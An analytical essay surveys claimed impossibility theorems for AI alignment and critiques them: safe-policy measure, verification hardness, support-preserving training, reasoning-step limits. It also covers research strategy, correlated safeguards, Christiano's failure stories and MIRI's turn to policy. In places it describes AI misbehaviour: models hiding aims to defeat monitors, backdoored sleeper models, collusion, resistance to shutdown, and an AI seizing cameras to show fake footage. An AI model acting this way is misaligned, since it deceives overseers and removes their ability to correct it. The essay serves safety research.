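The first of the five claims is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume among all possible settings of a network's parameters, as a line takes up no area in a plane. Yao gives each setting w a safety margin M(w) that varies continuously with w, and counts w as safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao then assumes, for the sake of contradiction, that the safe settings take up some volume. Some safe setting must then be a density point, which means that safe settings fill nearly all of any small enough region around it. Yao argues that every such region also contains an unsafe setting, and that this is a contradiction.

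A region can be almost entirely safe and still contain some unsafe settings. Because the margin is continuous, if it is above ε at one setting, it is also above ε at all settings close enough to that one, and these have nonzero volume. Suppose the margin is M(w) = 1 − |w| for a single parameter w, and a setting is safe when its margin is at least ε = 0.5. At w = 0.2 the margin is 0.8, and w has to move by more than 0.3 before the system becomes unsafe, so there are no unsafe settings arbitrarily close to 0.2. All settings from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe.

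Yao also reports a simulation in which 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but a random search would practically never find a member of a set with measure zero. The simulation is evidence for the weaker claim that safe policies were uncommon in that setup, and training doesn't choose policies at random as the simulation did.

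The claim about checking has a better proof. Yao builds a policy from a logical formula so that the policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. No known method decides this quickly for every formula. The proof covers error tolerances below 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of bits in the input. Yao says high-stakes systems will need an error rate of at most one in a billion. This is below 1/2ᵐ only when m is at most 29, which allows at most about 540 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For larger m, the proof doesn't apply to that tolerance. Testers could then try random inputs, and three billion without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

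Random tests don't protect against an attacker who searches for a rare bad input. Yao defends worst-case analysis on these grounds and adds that capable systems may seek out such inputs themselves. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a given system, but the hardness proof is about which systems are hardest to check. It relies on a policy deliberately built around a difficult formula, and developers can choose policies that are easier to check.

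Yao ends with three options: limit capability, accept risk without a guarantee, or look for systems that are safe by construction. The last is a research program, so even by Yao's account the theorems don't rule out everything.

### Universal approximators

A universal approximator is a kind of network that can approximate any continuous function as closely as its designers like, if it is large enough. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that any useful network of this kind must fail catastrophically. In the central step, Yao claims that such networks can approximate functions full of catastrophic points and concludes that a useful one must have such points.

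But a trained network may not compute the unstable functions its architecture can represent. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, even if its architecture can represent wildly unstable functions. Yao fills this gap by claiming that real tasks require unstable functions. The evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a very different answer. If a picture still shows a panda after such a change, however, the correct answer hasn't changed, so the function the network learned is unstable but the task doesn't require it to be.

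Yao also invokes a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney to argue that nearly all smooth functions are dense with catastrophic points. Whitney instead proved that a typical smooth map from one plane to another is regular everywhere except for folds along curves and cusps at isolated points.

The word "catastrophic" is also confusing, because in the paper it means a sharp change in behavior after a small change in input, whether or not it hurts anyone. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19.9 degrees and leaves it off at 20.1 behaves this way. For networks made of linear pieces, the paper counts the places where two pieces meet, but the slope jumps there while the output does not. For example, the function max(0, x) has such a place at x = 0, but when x rises from 0 to 0.001, the output also rises by only 0.001.

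In the paper's numerical example, Yao calculates that a network with two inputs can have a complexity of at most about 0.00003 if no more than 1% of its input space is to be catastrophic. Complexity here means something like the number of parameters, so even a network with one parameter exceeds the limit by a factor of about 35,000. The bound doesn't measure what makes AI dangerous, because it rules out even a network that small.

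Yao also rejects debate, interpretability, automated verification and AI-assisted alignment research, arguing that each needs a universal approximator. But a network can write a proof that a small, ordinary program then checks. The program only has to confirm that each step follows the rules of logic, so if the network makes a mistake, the program rejects the proof instead of giving a false guarantee.

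### From hard cases to no solution

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values don't provide one fixed target, that nobody can guarantee that a system meets a target even when there is one, and that aligned systems can still do harm together.

For the second claim, Großmann cites results showing that even simple properties of some neural networks are hard to verify in the worst case, though he acknowledges that restricted systems may be easier. He concludes that alignment "cannot generally be guaranteed" across relevant conditions of use. But a general guarantee can mean either a method that works for every system or a proof that one system behaves well on every input. The theorems limit the first kind of guarantee, but a developer needs the second. Großmann replies that guarantees have to hold in rare and difficult cases. They do have to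 hold for rare and difficult inputs, but that doesn't require the developer to verify the most difficult systems.

Großmann has a stronger objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove that a system is safe using a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The proof would be only as reliable as the model, even if verification were fast. For example, a proof that a delivery robot never hits anyone on the road is worth little if the model leaves out bicycles.

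Großmann also denies that near-perfect alignment is necessarily good enough. If a model fails once in ten million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails 100 times a day. These failures matter greatly if one of them can spread to other systems, and much less if each wastes a few minutes of someone's time. He gives reasons to expect some failures to spread, including autonomous replication and competitive pressure. Researchers can test these claims empirically, but the theorems about verification provide no evidence for them.

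The third claim doesn't need impossibility theorems either. Großmann cites a 2026 study of models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude, in which organizations of several models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. He notes that none of the studies he cites on group behavior established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. He wants society to invest now in its ability to withstand harm from AI instead of waiting for alignment to be solved, and that investment may be wise even if someone does solve alignment.

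### When a theorem condemns every design

Suppose a theorem proves that nobody can certify either of two designs as safe. One has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, and the other has a 1 in a million chance. The theorem applies equally to both, so it gives no reason to prefer the second, even though it is 10,000 times less likely to cause a disaster. A theorem that applies to every design therefore can't support ruling out one design family in favor of another. A researcher choosing between quantilizers, predictors and reward-trained agents needs results about how they differ.

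An impossibility theorem may support not building at all. Someone who won't accept a powerful system without a proof of safety should oppose building it if no proof will be available. But they would have to show that no proof will be available for that particular system, and Rice's theorem doesn't show this. Someone who would accept a small risk needs to know roughly how large the risk is. A theorem showing only that the risk is above zero doesn't help them, because people also accept some risk from bridges and airplanes. A proof that every sufficiently capable design had at least a 10% chance of killing everyone would be a powerful reason to stop, but none of these papers proves anything like that.

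### A narrower theorem about training

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider support-preserving training, which can raise or lower the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers but never reduces one to zero. If a harmful answer was possible before such training, it is still possible afterward. The proof takes only a few lines, because multiplying a positive probability by a positive number can't give zero.

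The remaining probability can be tiny. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and training multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If every harmful answer has a reward 20 points below every safe one, the chance of a harmful answer falls to about one in 48 billion. Whether that chance matters depends on how many people use the model and how hard some of them try to get a harmful answer.

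Dutt and colleagues also consider filters that can query the model only a limited number of times. They state that for any fixed limit, the rate of harmful answers can't fall below some positive floor, but they don't give a useful value for it. The claim also holds only if the filter must choose one of the model's answers. A filter that refused every request would reduce the rate to zero but be useless, while one that refused only when every candidate answer looked dangerous might still be useful.

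In their experiments, they gave models prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A simple filter generated several candidates and picked the one that looked least risky:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret this as a floor, though the rates were still falling at 64 queries. The limit on queries probably doesn't explain the remaining harm. If each of the largest model's answers had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, a perfect filter would practically always find a safe one among 64. The filter must have missed some harmful answers, or some prompts must have produced harmful answers nearly every time. The experiment also used keywords and similar signs both to filter answers and to judge them, so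 some of the answers counted as harmful may be mislabeled. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are weak and say that they don't claim alignment is impossible.

Even so, the theorem is more useful to designers than the broader ones because it identifies a feature they can change. Developers could block some outputs completely, or try to remove harmful abilities from the model instead of making it less likely to use them. Dutt and colleagues suggest research on methods that change what a model can represent.

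### Limits as design rules

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) tries to turn this use of theorems into a general method. Guo counts an impossibility result as a design specification if designers can calculate where the limit lies from observable features of the system, the result specifies how much performance suffers beyond the limit, and it leads to a rule for what to do instead.

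The main example is a limit on how many reasoning steps a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can carry out before its accuracy collapses. Guo estimates the limit as

2.74 × ln(number of layers) × √ln(width)

where width is the number of values the network uses to represent each piece of text. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this gives about 27 steps. The rule is to let the model reason on its own up to that limit, check its work redundantly up to twice the limit, and give longer problems to an external tool such as a symbolic planner. A task with 12 steps is below the limit, one with 40 needs redundant checks, and one with 60 should go to a tool.

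Being below the limit doesn't make a model reliable. In Guo's example of an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation, each step has a 3% chance of error, so 12 steps contain at least one error 31% of the time. Redundant checks should in theory reduce this to 3.2%, but the measured rate was 4.7% because the attempts tended to share mistakes.

The thesis is more practical than the broad impossibility papers, but its numbers are less certain than a theorem's would be. The proof that training can't remove the limit assumes a particular kind of task. The 2.74 figure is an empirical estimate from a curve fitted to twelve architectures and three tasks. The architectures include GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma 2, which are far behind current models, so developers would need new measurements before applying the rule.

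Guo also claims that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule," and lists the consensus theorem among earlier results with the same structure. That theorem identifies which assumptions matter, but it doesn't show how often a real network will fail to reach agreement, and other researchers had to work out the protocols that avoid the problem. The result on support-preserving training also meets Guo's conditions only in part. Developers can check whether a training method ever reduces a probability to zero, and they can learn from the theorem what to change, but not how much harm will remain if they don't change it.

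## Choosing between a new design and a repair

A theorem can show designers which assumption to change, but they still have to decide whether changing it is worth years of work. They could spend those years repairing a familiar design, or building a new one and persuading developers to use it.

### Five tests

Five questions help with the choice:

- Does the failure follow from the family's defining feature? The robot arm flipped its Lego block because of one badly chosen reward, which was no reason to give up reinforcement learning.
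- Do the argument's assumptions hold for systems people would build? Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown assumes that training has no influence on behavior in new situations, but today's language models do generalize.
- Is there an alternative that avoids the failure without recreating it? A predictor without goals becomes part of an agent once somebody keeps asking it for the most profitable action and carries out the answer.
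- Would developers adopt the alternative? Language models started out as tools that answered questions, and developers turned them into agents because agents get more done.
- Have repairs made progress? Changes to the training of language models have reduced whole classes of misbehavior, including cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

The case for a new design is strongest when the failure comes from the current design's defining feature, the argument's assumptions are realistic, and developers would use an alternative that doesn't have the same problem. If there is no such alternative, ruling out a family of designs means doing without those systems, so effort has to go into finding an alternative or passing laws that delay building. A repair makes more sense when the failure has a narrower cause, or when existing fixes also work on failures they weren't designed to address.

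Often nobody knows whether the assumptions hold, and the best research may then be to test them. Thorstad argues for this in the case of shutdown. If developers misjudge why agents resist shutdown, they may sacrifice performance to prevent a problem they don't have, and use technical and regulatory resources that would do more good elsewhere. Testing the assumptions also usually takes less work than redesigning the system, though testing today's models can't show what later ones will do.

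### How adoption changes the odds

Suppose a research group has time for one of two projects. One is a repair with a 10% chance of success, which developers would certainly use if it worked. The other is a new design with a 30% chance of success, which developers would adopt with probability *a* if it worked. The new design has a 0.3 × *a* chance of succeeding and being adopted, so it is the better choice only if *a* is more than one third. At *a* = 0.2 that chance is 6%, and at *a* = 0.5 it is 15%.

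Now suppose the group could try three repairs with the effort one new design would take. If the repairs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the new design is better only if *a* is above 90%. But if the same obstacle would defeat all three, trying three is no better than trying one, and *a* again needs to exceed only one third. Fixes for a patch-resistant problem tend to fail for a common reason, so trying many easy ones may add very little to the chance of success.

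A new design may also take longer. If there is a 50% chance that dangerous systems arrive before it is ready, its chance of helping falls to 0.15 × *a*, and *a* has to exceed two thirds. A pause long enough to finish the work would lower that threshold back to one third. Two people can agree about every technical argument and still favor different research because one expects governments to slow AI development.

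A failed attempt can also help the next project. Suppose the group has time for both projects, one after the other, and a failed repair would teach researchers enough to raise the new design's chance of success from 30% to 40%. With *a* at 0.5, starting with the repair gives an overall chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 28%. Starting with the new design gives 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 23.5% if that work teaches nothing useful for the repair. With these numbers, the group should start with the repair. This would hold even if developers were certain to adopt the new design, which would then be three times as likely to succeed as the repair if each were tried on its own.

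None of these probabilities is known, but *a* is unusual because people can change it. Dung and Mai (2025) suggest in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that publicly funded projects, which face less pressure to keep up with competitors, could pursue designs that private companies won't. They also call for political action to make developers more willing and able to bear a safety tax. Public money solves only part of the problem, since companies building riskier systems would still have to switch to the new design or accept it as a check on their own.

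### Two ways to be wrong

Researchers can abandon a family of designs that someone could have fixed, as many did with neural networks after *Perceptrons*. This mistake is often reversible, because the mathematics is still there when people return to it. It does more harm if companies keep building those designs after the people most worried about them have left, because nobody has then been working on the repair.

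Researchers may instead keep working on a family of designs that nobody can fix. They lose years of work, and they may produce a repair that appears to work, which encourages others to build a system they would otherwise have left alone.

Which of these errors is worse depends on whether the decision is about studying a family of designs or building it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a family is fixable. Count a wasted research program as a loss of 1, giving up a fixable family as a loss of 20, and a disaster from building an unfixable one as a loss of 1,000. Studying the family has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while giving it up has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it is worth studying. Building it without a repair has an expected loss of at least 900. The same evidence can therefore justify a ban on deploying the family and still support research on repairing it.

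That result reverses, though, if studying the family raises the chance that somebody builds it without a repair by even 0.2 percentage points. This adds 0.002 × 900 = 1.8 to the expected loss from studying it, bringing the total to 2.7, and giving the family up is then better. People who agree that a design is probably hopeless can still disagree about whether to research it if they disagree about whether the research makes anyone more likely to build it.

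### Safeguards that fail together

Developers don't have to rely on a single method. Dung and Mai report that one of OpenAI's core safety principles is defense in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Google DeepMind also appeals to the idea when it discusses the misuse of AI. A company that takes this approach would judge a new method by what it adds to the methods already in use.

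How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Two safeguards that each fail 20% of the time fail together 4% of the time if their failures are independent, and 20% of the time if they fail in exactly the same cases. Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the model hides its aims in 10% of cases, which defeats both safeguards, and that in the other 90% each fails independently about 11% of the time. Each still fails 20% of the time overall, but they now fail together about 11% of the time. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness cannot bring the rate at which they all fail below 10%.

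A less reliable safeguard can then be the better addition. If the first safeguard fails 20% of the time, adding one that fails 40% of the time, but independently, lowers the rate of joint failure to 8%. Dung and Mai say research should often favor methods with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same cases as other methods.

They examined seven methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has another model rate the answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the stronger model will outperform it. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. The others were debate, the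 Scientist AI, and iterated amplification, in which a person divides tasks among AI helpers and trains the next system on the combined result.

For each method, they asked whether any of seven conditions might make it fail:

| Method | Developers won't pay a safety tax | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Work as hard to judge as to do | Dangerous generalization |
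|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

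The three cheapest ways of training on feedback (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization) share five weaknesses, so a developer who uses all three has much less protection than three independent methods would give. Dung and Mai cite experimental evidence for this kind of overlap from a 2024 study by Hubinger and others. The study tested models with a backdoor, which misbehaved only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on good examples and training on adversarial inputs could together fail to remove the backdoor.

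Dung and Mai see a potentially large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering, since the only weakness they mark for both is dangerous generalization. They recommend that the leading companies find out whether debate works in practice and fits into current training. Developers are least likely to pay for the designs with the fewest weaknesses, the Scientist AI and iterated amplification. This is again a choice between a repair and a new design, with a low value of *a*.

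Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and some entries are doubtful. In their discussion, they are more critical of two of the methods, writing that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion and that extreme capability is a weakness of the Scientist AI. They also say that methods based on a network's internals could fail if important behavior has no stable internal pattern, but this isn't among the seven conditions. A "yes" doesn't indicate how likely a condition is, or how often the method would fail under it.

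The safety tax also differs from the other columns because a combination's tax is at least as high as that of its most expensive safeguard. A second safeguard can catch a deceptive model that gets past the first, but a cheap safeguard doesn't make developers more willing to pay for an expensive one.

They suggest a middle option between dropping a design and adopting it. Developers could keep some methods in reserve, such as Thornley's agents, and switch to them if resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem. This partly answers Thorstad's worry about making sacrifices to solve a problem that may not exist, because keeping a method in reserve takes research money but doesn't reduce performance. The plan depends on somebody noticing the problem while developers can still switch.

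### Christiano's search for counterexamples

Some researchers work in a way that makes this choice less stark. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the method. He also rejects methods that would leave developers unable to compete, so he considers from the beginning whether developers would adopt a method.

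His examples show how a rejected method leads to the next one. In the simplest, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out a plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans whose videos look good. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show people fake footage that looks better than any real future.

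Developers could train AI assistants to point out consequences the raters would miss. But suppose the AI's model of the world also predicts things no camera records, such as what code is running on a computer, and that the model came from a search too large to divide among assistants. Developers would have to rely on the model to keep up with competitors who do, but the AI may then again choose a plan that fools the cameras, and the assistants would have no way to check.

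The next proposal is to search only for models of the world that people can understand with help. Christiano imagined this failing with an AI that represents everything as atoms. Facts about people and computers would add nothing to its predictions, so nothing would lead the search to include them. This story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano still thought a milder version was plausible, in which the AI's concepts are unfamiliar to people, so he went back to improving the method.

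In this practice, a failure story rules out one version and becomes a requirement for the next. Shah asked in the comments how to tell when a story is convincing enough to justify looking for another algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't, and that no clear line separates a big change to an algorithm from a new one. Such a low bar for rejection is reasonable when the method exists only on paper and rejecting it wastes a few weeks of thought, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to abandon a family of methods with ten years of experiments behind it.

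Rejecting a method whenever it has a plausible failure story might also rule out every method. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no such story at 25% to 50%. If all his ideas failed, he would try to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to proceed in parallel.

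Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since taken up narrower mathematical problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights. On average across many such networks, it needs less computation to reach a given accuracy than running the network on random inputs does. Whether such an algorithm works is a much more precise question than whether a failure story is plausible.

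### MIRI's move to policy

MIRI, which developed much of the early theory of failure arguments, no longer works mainly on repairs or new designs. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

The institute had changed course before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2017 it began new research projects that relied more on engineering. Three years later Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed," meaning that he and Yudkowsky didn't have enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

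Bourgon gives two reasons for MIRI's move to policy. First, MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. Second, politicians and the public had responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI had expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better, or at least to build the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of.

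These reasons are about how much time is left and which long shot is best, so they don't imply that alignment is unsolvable. A policy campaign can be a better choice than more research even if it will probably fail. Suppose technical work has a 10% chance of success in the time available and a 30% chance with ten more years. A campaign with a 5% chance of winning those years adds 0.05 × 20, or one percentage point, to the overall odds. If the same people's research would raise the 10% only to 10.5%, they should campaign. But the extra years help only if somebody uses them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the unusual view that people shouldn't use them to attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance it.

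MIRI's announcement of the change includes a dissent from a staff member who expected research to remain MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. This person wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and thought that influencing decision makers at AI companies would achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for regulation. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. In that case, the campaign in the example would fail to win the ten years and would also lower the 10%.

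MIRI has kept to its new strategy. MIRI (2025) projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. MIRI also continued to support a small amount of technical alignment work. A halt can also fail, for example if a developer secretly spreads a training run across many sites. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published work on detecting such runs.

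At least one leading developer has moved somewhat closer to MIRI's position. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic supported having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. MIRI used the occasion to ask its readers to press politicians for an international halt, which goes further than the option Anthropic supported. Anthropic has released more capable models since the statement.
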